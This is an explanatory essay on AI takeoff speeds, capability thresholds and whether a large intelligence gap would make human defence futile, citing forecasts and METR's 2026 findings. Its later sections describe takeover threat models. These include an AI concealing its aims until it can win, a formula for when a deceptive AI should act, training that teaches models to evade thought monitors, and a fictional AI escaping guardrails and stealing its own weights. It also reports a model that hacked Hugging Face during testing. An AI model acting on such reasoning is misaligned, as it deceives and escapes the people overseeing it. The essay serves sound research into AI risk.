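# Capability thresholds in AI takeoff: when would an intelligence gap make human defence futile?

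## What does it mean for an AI to be far above humans?

Researchers have argued for decades about how fast artificial intelligence would move past human ability once it got close. They call the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it the *takeoff*. A related question is how far above humans a system would have to be before people could no longer contain it, compete with it or win a fight against it. Some writers hold that past a certain gap no human defence has a meaningful chance. Others doubt that such a gap exists, or that a machine could reach it before people noticed and reacted. It is hard to judge between these views without knowing what the gap measures.

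A *superintelligence*, as most of these writers use the word, is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Containment* means limiting what an AI can reach and do, whatever it wants, for example by running it on machines with no internet connection. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder (an AI, a company, a state) dominate every rival. The term's usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The lead required depends on the state of the world. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a technology that would have been enough for world domination in the year 1000 but might not be today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler has to withstand later attacks too. An AI could wreck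 civilisation and perish in the process without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage.

### From Good to Bostrom

The oldest definition still in use comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes Good's claim that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

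Good didn't specify how large a gap "far surpass" requires, and he compared the machine with one man at a time. Later writers have used different comparisons. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also used the best individual brains, in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The MIT professor Max Tegmark, in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (September 2026), described an AI, or a cluster of AIs, smarter than all eight billion people together as a clear case of superintelligence. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sets a standard between these two. He reserves "full" artificial general intelligence for systems that match or beat top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, and he places superintelligence beyond that. No single human matches top experts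 across all those tasks, though a large group of such experts might do so jointly. The choice of comparison matters because humans would defend themselves together, so a machine could pass Good's test and still be outmatched by a few thousand well-organised people.

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. *Weak superhumanity* is a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. *Strong superhumanity* involves more than speed, and Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like. To illustrate it, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from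 a thousand years of dog life. If not, some gaps in intelligence cannot be closed by giving the lesser mind more time. Vinge thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to the future, although the escape in his prison example requires only the weak kind.

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence. The first, *speed superintelligence*, does what a human does, but faster. His example is a whole brain emulation, a human brain copied into software in working detail. In a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, an emulation running at ten thousand times biological speed reads a book in seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are roughly right, since four hours at the first speed equal about four and a half years of unbroken thought, and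 eight hours at the second equal a little over nine hundred years. To such a fast mind, the outside world would barely seem to move, and a dropped teacup would take hours to reach the carpet.

*Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together. A million copies of one very able AI engineer, all assigned to one project, would be a candidate. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, this form works best on tasks that can be split into parallel parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. On other tasks it is a poor substitute for speed. Ten ordinary people searching the internet side by side find a fact only a bit sooner than one would, while one person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner. In 1998, Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because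 they are not intellects and do many things worse than one brain, such as holding a real-time conversation. The book does admit collectives, but only those that vastly outperform every present cognitive system across many general domains, so existing institutions still do not qualify.

It is unclear how much more a group achieves as it grows. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 5*, one reader used four lists of significant advances to claim that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists grew. A graphene researcher replied that the easy experiments had already been done. The researcher said the first graphene paper needed a fairly simple set-up, but each of their own experiments since had been far more complicated than the last. The first reader's count was unpublished, so the figure deserves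 little weight. But if either commenter is right, a scientific community a thousand times the size of today's could be much less than a thousand times as productive.

*Quality superintelligence* can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, but is not necessarily faster at the ones they can. The usual analogy is the difference between other animals and people, as in Vinge's example of the dog. Physics offers a weaker example among humans. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading language model, reports that physicists generally think someone else would soon have found special relativity, because the experimental evidence was already there. Far less evidence pointed towards general relativity (astronomers did know of a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newtonian gravity left unexplained), and without Einstein its discovery might have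 taken much longer. More physicists, or faster ones, would not obviously have eliminated that delay.

Bostrom thinks the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly but could eventually do the same things, because each could build the others. This requires a starting mind capable of the necessary research. A sped-up human mind might be capable of it, but a sped-up dog mind would not be, and Vinge made an exception only for a dog mind that someone had cleverly rewired first.

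### Measuring a gap

Chess has the clearest measure of a gap in ability. The Elo system, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, gives every player a number based purely on results. If the stronger player's number is *d* points higher, the weaker player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where a win counts one point and a draw half. With *d* = 400 the denominator is 1 + 10, so the weaker player can expect one eleventh of the points and the stronger player ten elevenths: ten to one. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio by ten.

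| Rating gap | Weaker side's expected score | Ratio of expected scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.24 | about 3 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 100 to 1 |
| 1,200 | 0.001 | 1,000 to 1 |

Rating gaps in the Elo formula add up. If A is rated 400 points above B and B is rated 400 above C, the formula predicts odds of a hundred to one in A's favour against C, even if the two never meet. A program can therefore be rated far above every human through a chain of intermediate opponents, though at the far end of the chain the rating is more extrapolation than observation. The weaker player's expected score shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so on an Elo-like scale "no meaningful chance" has to mean a chance below some level that people have chosen.

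General ability has no scale like chess's Elo rating. Elo works because players begin with equal forces, follow fixed rules, get an unambiguous result and can play repeatedly. Aguirre considers even the phrase "human level" shaky, because people differ enormously at any given kind of cognitive work and because intelligence has many dimensions, which may be related quite differently in a machine than in a person. A system would surely be far beyond humans on some of them while still well below on others. Quality, unlike speed, has no units, and *Superintelligence 5* concedes that it is not obvious how one would multiply it by a particular factor. Vinge is using a number rhetorically when he imagines a willing slave with "1000 times your capabilities in every way".

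A machine's lead also depends on the task. Computers are astronomically better than people at multiplying large numbers. *Intermediate Superintelligence* puts their lead in chess much lower, more like an assault rifle against a musket than a space laser against a wooden club. When the essay appeared, computers trailed competent humans in software engineering and in writing novels. It suggests this may be because the number of combinations in open-ended problems grows so quickly that each step beyond a talented human is harder than the last. If so, machines might never pull very far ahead in the areas that matter most in a conflict. Bostrom's case for a large gap rests mainly on hardware and copying. Electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and can exchange signals about two million times faster, and a digital mind can be duplicated with its skills intact. He grants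 that we do not know how smart a mind can get. The hardware figures show that very fast minds are possible, but not that they would far surpass humans at open-ended problems.

Outcomes also depend on things other than ability. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. That may be true over centuries but false over shorter periods, when equipment can limit what ability achieves. A brilliant worker on an assembly line moves no faster than the line, and AI researchers wait on scarce computing hardware. Luck matters too. Because of the dice, a backgammon player can win more games against a far better opponent than a chess player with the same deficit in skill could. Real conflicts involve unequal resources and a good deal of chance, so even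 a reliable measure of ability would not translate directly into odds of winning.

### The range in between

Discussions of superintelligence tend to skip to systems that are as far above humans as humans are above mice. *Intermediate Superintelligence* focuses on the earlier period, when AI begins to modestly exceed people at almost all economically meaningful tasks. It treats the start of this period as the deadline for learning to manage systems smarter than ourselves. During the period, people would get practice at managing them, and there would be some alarming but recoverable incidents. The paper expects this period to be messy and to last years, if not decades. That duration is one writer's judgement, but the distinction between modest and vast superiority doesn't depend on it.

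Modest advantages can multiply into a large one. A worker whose plan has twice as many steps, and who takes twice as long over each step, needs four times as long for the job, and a big project has many more places where such delays can multiply. The essay uses an old puzzle to show how a better method saves steps. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour each, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. One can work out how far the fly travels by adding up an infinite series of ever-shorter trips, or by noticing that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly has covered 15 miles. The difference is larger still on a task at the edge of someone's ability, where a small improvement can turn failure into routine success. Because of this *threshold effect*, a large change in outcome from a small change in some underlying quantity,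 a system only slightly better than the best people could be far ahead of them on the hardest and newest problems while barely ahead on ordinary work. The essay leaves open whether AI research is that kind of problem. A superintelligent researcher might be three times as productive as a human one, or a thousand times.

As of late 2026, nobody has built a superintelligence, and the best systems are hard to compare with people on any single scale. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), published in February, described their performance as "jagged". Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and that figure has probably risen since. Yet leading systems struggled to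 count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. In September, CBS News reported on a model that had hacked the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing it. Tegmark told CBS that the change was in how close people had come to "being outsmarted", while Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans.

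## Which capability thresholds have been proposed, and why would they change the debate?

Capability can rise smoothly and still have abrupt effects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence, makes this point with nuclear fission in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* The page is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The *multiplication factor* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation.

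Suppose each neutron in a chain reaction leads to an average of 0.99 neutrons in the next generation. Starting from one neutron, all the generations add up to 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 neutrons, and the reaction dies out. If the average is 1.01, the thousandth generation alone contains 1.01^1000 neutrons, or about 21,000, and the number is still growing. The neutrons themselves behave the same way in both cases, and a little more uranium is enough to raise the average from 0.99 to 1.01.

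Physicists could locate this threshold in advance. Before the first reactor ran in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team measured the factor in smaller piles of uranium and graphite and worked out how large the full pile needed to be. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. MIRI admits it doesn't know where any threshold lies or how close today's systems are to one. The fission analogy is a good reason not to be reassured by smooth progress, but it can't show that AI has a threshold of this kind.

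### Humans and chimpanzees

MIRI's evidence that intelligence has thresholds comes from evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. Humans have some different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but no special module for engineering, and the main difference in gross anatomy is that the human brain is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet humans developed abilities that chimpanzees lack, such as the ability to travel to the Moon.

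The timing fits this account poorly. People have had brains about as large as ours for some 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they lived by hunting and gathering. The population and the stock of knowledge each generation inherited grew later. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that every earlier intelligence explosion was social rather than individual. MIRI could fairly answer that chimpanzees had the same 300,000 years and accumulated very little knowledge, so something about human brains must have made the accumulation possible. But then the threshold was an ability to build on what others know, and AI systems have learned from human writing from the start. MIRI itself grants that language and science may not be thresholds for AI for this reason, but suggests that some other missing piece, such as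 long-term memory, might be.

Size is also a poor guide to where a threshold would be. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. GPT-4, released four years later, has 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate, or 1,200 times as many. That growth equals five to six successive steps as large as the one from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. The models improved a great deal, but no single step opened a gap like the one between the two species. Parameters are not brain tissue, so this doesn't refute the comparison, but it does make it hard to predict anything from the figure of "three or four times". The chimpanzee case is only one example, and it makes a threshold in AI plausible without indicating where it would be.

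### When AI research feeds on itself

MIRI's other candidate is the start of the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. This resembles fission more closely, because each generation of machines designs the next. In his 2014 book, Bostrom uses *crossover* for the point past which an AI's own work, rather than people's work on it, drives most of its further improvement. This is narrower than the *crossover point*, the level of capability at which humans can no longer contain an AI or hold their own against it. A system could pass Bostrom's crossover while still confined to a data centre under human control.

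*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent treatment. Its twenty-two authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. It focuses on software because a company can deploy a better program almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years. Once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ. This larger workforce would produce better AI systems, which would enlarge the workforce again.

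More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because discoveries get harder as a field uses up the easy ones. The balance between the two depends on a quantity *r*, the returns to research effort. Suppose that AI does all the research. Let *R* be the total research effort so far, and *A* the amount of research that the current systems can do in a month. Then *r* is the number of times *A* doubles whenever *R* doubles. Each doubling of *R* multiplies the speed of research by 2^*r*, but the next doubling requires twice as much work. So each doubling takes

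2 / 2^*r* = 2^(1 − *r*)

times as long as the one before. At *r* = 1 they all take equally long, and progress continues at a steady rate. At *r* = 0.8 each takes about 15% longer than the last and progress fades. At *r* = 1.2 each takes about 13% less time, and progress speeds up. The threshold is at 1, as it is in fission.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half of full automation.

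Several things could prevent or slow a software-driven explosion. The estimates of *r* rest on limited historical data, and they describe what happens after full automation, which no company has reached. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. The available data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but nobody yet knows whether they do. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and training a leading model can take three months or more, however clever its designers are.

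The time each round takes matters more than the formula suggests. With *r* above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, which at *r* = 1.5 is only about three and a half times the length of the first doubling. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't become infinite in this way unless the *generation time*, the time taken to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. If each trip took even a week, growth would stay finite. It could still be very fast, and Ord describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

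It would also be hard to tell when the loop had passed its threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines the threshold as the point where AI progress would accelerate even if computing power and the number of human researchers stopped growing. The paper separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computing on those tasks. Gains in efficiency alone eventually stall because the tasks AI can't do limit overall progress. The paper adds that there is no agreed way to measure how much of the research AI has automated.

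Besides speeding up AI research, automation could weaken human oversight of it. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose both the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A system with the wrong goals might then corrupt the design of its successors. Humans could therefore lose their influence over later systems while the AI was still far too weak to defeat them.

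### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It also says AI able to design its own successor without human help is "not inevitable".

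Researchers can produce eight times as much code without producing eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, analysed the eightfold figure in a post that he presents as his own opinion. If other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise even code output only up to a limit. A reader of the post calculated that researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their output. An eightfold rise therefore shows that the bottleneck was not strict. It may also show that people write more code, some of it not very useful, when coding takes less effort.

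Until November, sceptics could point out that nobody had found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. TheZvi's newsletter post on recursive self-improvement, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models supported them, since the rate of improvement looked unchanged apart from one jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

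For its report of 5 November 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, including scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

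Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists the reasons for caution. METR would not be surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to twelve times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended this in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the removed details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

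The best current evidence is that one company's pace has roughly doubled, on a measure that outsiders can't fully inspect. This is still some way from a self-sustaining loop. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Its record gives some reason to take its judgement seriously. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument that the risk from automated research was very low.

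### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, divides progress towards superintelligence into steps. An *Automated Coder* fully automates coding, to the point that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* automates all of AI research, including judging which ideas are worth trying. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* can automate all white-collar work. The last step is superintelligence, which the *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines in the usual way. Each step has a different effect. An Automated Coder makes AI research cheaper, while a Superhuman AI Researcher could remove people from that research altogether, even if it were still poor at, say, diplomacy.

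For human defence, the intervals between these steps matter at least as much as the dates. In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented the group's first scenario, in which AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, well under a year later. The post described this as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario" rather than the team's central guess. The December 2025 model was much slower. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, just over three years apart.

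In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts earlier again, mainly because of METR's report. In the new forecast, quoted in TheZvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, all the forecasters think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in about 2030. TheZvi thinks the chance that it arrives in 2027 is somewhat below half.

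Forecasts that shift several years later and then back again within twelve months aren't very reliable as dates. They are more useful for showing how wide the range of possible timelines is. A government that prepared for three years of near-human AI would be in serious trouble if that period lasted only six months.

### Thresholds of power

None of those milestones measures whether an AI could beat people in a conflict. An essay on an online forum, *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, proposes one that does. A *strategically superhuman* agent is better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. This takes the skills of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen, such as predicting how people will behave, building coalitions, and gathering resources over years while adjusting the plan. The agent can lack other skills, such as solving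 a Rubik's cube, because it can pay someone who has them. The essay counts humanity as having lost as soon as somebody creates such an agent without giving it goals compatible with human interests or enforcing limits on what it can do.

One reader objected that people will have AI tools as well, so the best human groups will keep improving and an AI agent might never overtake them. The essay's author accepted this as possible in principle, but expected AI systems to be able to copy many of the same aids. Another reader imagined a strategically gifted agent on a laptop with hardly any money, and doubted that its existence would end human control. The author replied that resources count, and that an agent without the means to act on its plans isn't strategically superhuman.

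That reply saves the definition but makes it less informative. If an agent qualifies only once it can rival the strongest human groups in practice, it is unsurprising that humans are in trouble when it appears. The definition still leaves open how much skill an agent needs to get from the laptop to that position.

In 2020, Kokotajlo drew attention to a moment that may come earlier, the *point of no return*, after which humans can no longer change the outcome, even if nothing visible has happened yet. He argued that people working to reduce the danger should plan around that moment rather than the day an AI takes over, because nothing they do in between will help. The point of no return doesn't correspond to any fixed level of capability. A fairly modest AI might bring it about if governments came to depend on it so heavily that they would never switch it off.

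This threshold may also be impossible to observe. TheZvi expects humanity to gradually lose the ability to change course, rather than lose it in a single moment, though he still finds the concept useful. When Lifland wrote in November that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months, someone asked what would follow if that had already happened three months earlier. An OpenAI employee complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean something much milder. The most concrete test anyone suggested in the exchange was whether AI systems would stop humans who tried to shut them down.

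The philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses on a range of capability rather than a single point. The range begins where AI can greatly help with safety, for example by researching how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. It ends where AI could disempower people despite the defences in place at the time, so better defences would raise the upper end. The range may not exist, because the abilities that make an AI useful for safety research might also be enough to make it dangerous.

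If the range exists, the speed of progress determines how long people have before AI crosses it. Suppose crossing it would take four years at the pace of 2024. At twice that pace, it would take two years. At ten times that pace, the rate Chan and colleagues derive for a fully automated research loop, it would take less than five months, which leaves very little time to find a mistake, correct it and check that the correction works.

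### Does speed change the outcome?

MIRI's argument that AI would kill everyone requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans. MIRI thinks a very fast takeoff is fairly likely, but it expects everyone to die after a slow one too. On this view, thresholds affect how soon people must act, but not the outcome MIRI expects. MIRI says it would be a mistake to wait until AI is a little better than every human at everything, because progress can speed up suddenly. Its example is that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to travel the rest.

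Part of the case is that a safety method must eventually work in conditions where no one has been able to test it, however long AI stays below the crossover point. Below that point, people can see and repair the damage if a method fails, but above it a failure may leave nobody able to repair anything. Yudkowsky expects many things to change between the two situations, including what the AI can do and how much of its design comes from earlier AIs. Researchers might foresee most of these changes but miss one that makes the method fail.

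Critics reply that several years of AI near human level would greatly change the analysis. People could use those systems to work on safety and have them monitor one another, and everyone would see what the technology could do before the most dangerous version existed. One critic judged that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely, though this was a personal estimate with no calculation behind it. Some of these critics think the danger is very large, but they object to an argument that goes straight from today's systems to vastly superhuman ones.

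In 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people must get the goals of a sufficiently powerful AI right on the first critical try, but argued that they can still learn from earlier experiments and failures. Every test differs from real use in some way, and the difference is usually harmless. It matters if the AI is working against its testers, because such an AI would have reason to behave well until misbehaviour could succeed. A slow takeoff therefore helps a lot if failures show up early and people act on them, but much less if the AI hides them.

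People might also see the failures and carry on, and the evidence from 2026 is not very encouraging. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's chief executive called on 12 September for the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. At the time, METR was inside the company collecting the data that showed its progress had roughly doubled.

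Christiano had long expected a gradual takeoff. By September he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In November he said AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. He evidently still thinks people could use more time well, but he no longer expects them to get it without a pause.

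## Why might a very large gap make human defence futile?

The *futility claim* is that no human defence has a meaningful chance above some capability gap. Its best-known statement is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022), a long list of reasons to expect that powerful AI will kill everyone. He and Soares made the case again for general readers in their 2025 book. Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the book compares humanity facing a superintelligence to an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern army.

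The argument has three premises:

1. A mind far more capable than ours would find courses of action that we cannot foresee.
2. We can predict that it would win a conflict with us, even though we cannot predict how.
3. It would hide its aims and abilities until it expected to win, so we would get no warning while we could still act on it.

It follows that human defence would have no meaningful chance against such a mind if people stood in the way of something it wanted, and that people's inability to think of a plan that would defeat them is no reassurance. Yudkowsky argues separately that a superintelligence would have such aims. Someone who rejects that argument can still accept the futility claim, which concerns only who would win.

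### Options that people cannot foresee

Yudkowsky illustrates the first premise with an air conditioner, which compresses a gas, lets the heat escape outdoors and then allows the gas to expand and cool. Thirteenth-century engineers could study the complete design and still not understand why cold air comes out, because they wouldn't know the physics it relies on. MIRI calls a strategy "magic" from the loser's point of view if the loser could see all of it and still not understand why it works. Yudkowsky expects human psychology to offer many opportunities for such strategies, since people understand their own minds poorly. Optical illusions and hypnosis already produce odd effects on a small scale.

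He allows an exception for very simple situations, such as noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where anyone who has learned to play properly can draw against any opponent, however clever. A capability gap therefore matters only in situations complicated enough to contain surprises. Biology, computer networks and politics are surely complicated enough, so the exception doesn't help defenders much in a conflict over the whole world. It does suggest that they gain something by keeping whatever an AI has to deal with as simple as possible.

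Yudkowsky also thinks people couldn't protect themselves by checking an AI's plans in advance. If they could work out every effect of a plan, he argues, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. This is too strong as a general rule. Humans may be unable to find the prime factors of a huge number, but anyone with a calculator can check proposed factors by multiplying them together. Likewise, a simple program can check a formal proof that no mathematician could have found. The rule is much more convincing for a new drug or a political campaign, where the results depend on cells or voters that nobody fully understands. People might therefore reasonably accept an AI's proofs even if they couldn't judge its business advice.

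### An unknown move and a winning move

The second premise, that the AI has a winning move, is easy to confuse with the first, that we cannot predict its move. Noughts and crosses shows the difference. A perfect player can open on any of nine squares, so someone trying to guess which one will usually be wrong, yet none of the nine openings wins against correct play.

People can predict that a strong chess program will beat a human without predicting its moves, because the two sides start with equal forces and the programs have won a great many such games. There is no comparable record of superintelligences fighting humanity, and the two sides wouldn't start with equal forces, so a prediction that the superintelligence would win has to rest on other grounds.

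Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* describes one way an AI could defeat humanity, in which it orders custom proteins by email and uses them to start building molecular machines. He presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and says it would probably think of something better. This is the right kind of argument, because one workable route is enough to show that a winning move exists. But if this route would not work, it does not establish a lower bound. The argument then rests on the essay's more general claim that a sufficiently capable mind with a reasonable channel to the outside world would not find it difficult to gain overwhelming power. That claim is very close to the conclusion the argument is meant to establish.

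An attacking AI only needs a plan that beats the defences people have actually built, and it may be able to study them first. Hackers have a similar advantage, since they need to find only one hole while the defender has to close all of them. But an attacker facing several barriers in a row has to get past every one.

The book's takeover story has many such barriers. Its fictional AI, Sable, evades its safety guardrails, steals a copy of itself, runs that copy unmonitored, gets into biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and invents microscopic factories. Kraus replies that people could make a takeover harder at each step, for instance by tightening security at AI companies and laboratories.

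If each of these seven steps had an 80% chance of success, the whole plan would work about 21% of the time (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21). Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that Sable's route is only an illustration, and that a superintelligence would have many others. If it had ten independent routes, each with a 21% chance of success, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one worked. But it could try them in turn only if people didn't respond to the first failure. Its chances therefore depend heavily on how well it could hide its attempts.

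### Hiding until it can win

Yudkowsky argues that an AI with aims its makers dislike would seriously consider killing and replacing them only once it fully expected to succeed and saw little to gain from waiting another month. Until then it would have reason to behave well, and tests could not show what it would do once it had the option. MIRI adds that the AI could deliberately behave in ways that misled people about how intelligent it was. Yudkowsky also guesses, while admitting his ignorance, that about half of the problems in controlling a superintelligence would first appear after such deception had begun.

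Reading an AI's thoughts would be an obvious way to catch it. An essay in the magazine Persuasion that rejects the whole case for AI doom claims that users can already do this by opening a leading chatbot's "thinking" display. That would be a powerful defence if the display completely and accurately recorded what the system was computing. Yudkowsky doubts that it would stay accurate under pressure. He argues that training an AI to avoid setting off a detector of bad thoughts leads partly to fewer bad thoughts and partly to bad thoughts that the detector misses. This is a reason to avoid training on the detector's results, but not a reason to go without a detector.

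Waiting also carries risks for the AI. Let *p* be its chance of winning if it acts now, *q* its chance if it acts in a month, and *h* the chance that people expose, retrain or replace it in the meantime. Waiting is the better choice only if

(1 − *h*) × *q* > *p*

Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of winning now and would have a 60% chance in a month. If the risk of losing its opportunity in that time is 10%, waiting gives it a 54% chance, so it should wait. If the risk is 20%, waiting gives it only a 48% chance, so it should act now. This risk would be higher if the AI's developer replaced its models every few months, or if a rival was about to build something stronger. A perfectly rational AI might therefore attack at even odds, long before it was sure to win. An AI might also misjudge its chances, as governments do when they start wars they lose.

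The argument from concealment is strongest for a system so far ahead that it risks little by waiting. It is weaker for that system's predecessors, which would risk more by waiting and would be worse at deception. The model that hacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests, for example, did not wait until it could defeat anyone. People can learn from incidents like this, but a much more capable system might not make the same mistakes.

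### What could count against the argument?

If a dangerous AI would behave just like a safe one, people can learn very little from good behaviour. Suppose a safe AI always passes a set of tests and a deceptive one passes 99% of the time. A pass then lowers the odds that the AI is deceptive by only 1%. If deceptive AIs pass just 20% of the time, a pass cuts those odds to a fifth. The value of a test depends on how often it detects deceptive AIs, which researchers can try to measure by building models with hidden aims. Yudkowsky accepts that producing a problem early in this way could help, but his doubts about methods that nobody can test on a superintelligence also apply here.

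If a team of experts spends a year looking for a way an AI could take over and finds nothing, that is mildly reassuring about an AI slightly more capable than the team. It is hardly reassuring about an AI that exceeds them as much as they exceed a child. Yudkowsky is therefore right that the lack of a known, concrete plan is little comfort when the gap is very large. But it is no reason to think that a winning plan exists, either.

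The futility claim is also hard to refute because it refers only to "some" gap. If people defended themselves successfully against one system, a believer could still say that the next would defeat them. The claim becomes testable once somebody names a level of ability and the defences it is supposed to overcome. Evidence against it could then include monitors that kept catching planted deception as models improved, or contests in which extra ability brought diminishing gains. Such results would raise the level of ability at which people should expect defence to fail, though they would not show that defence works at every level.

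### Intelligence and power

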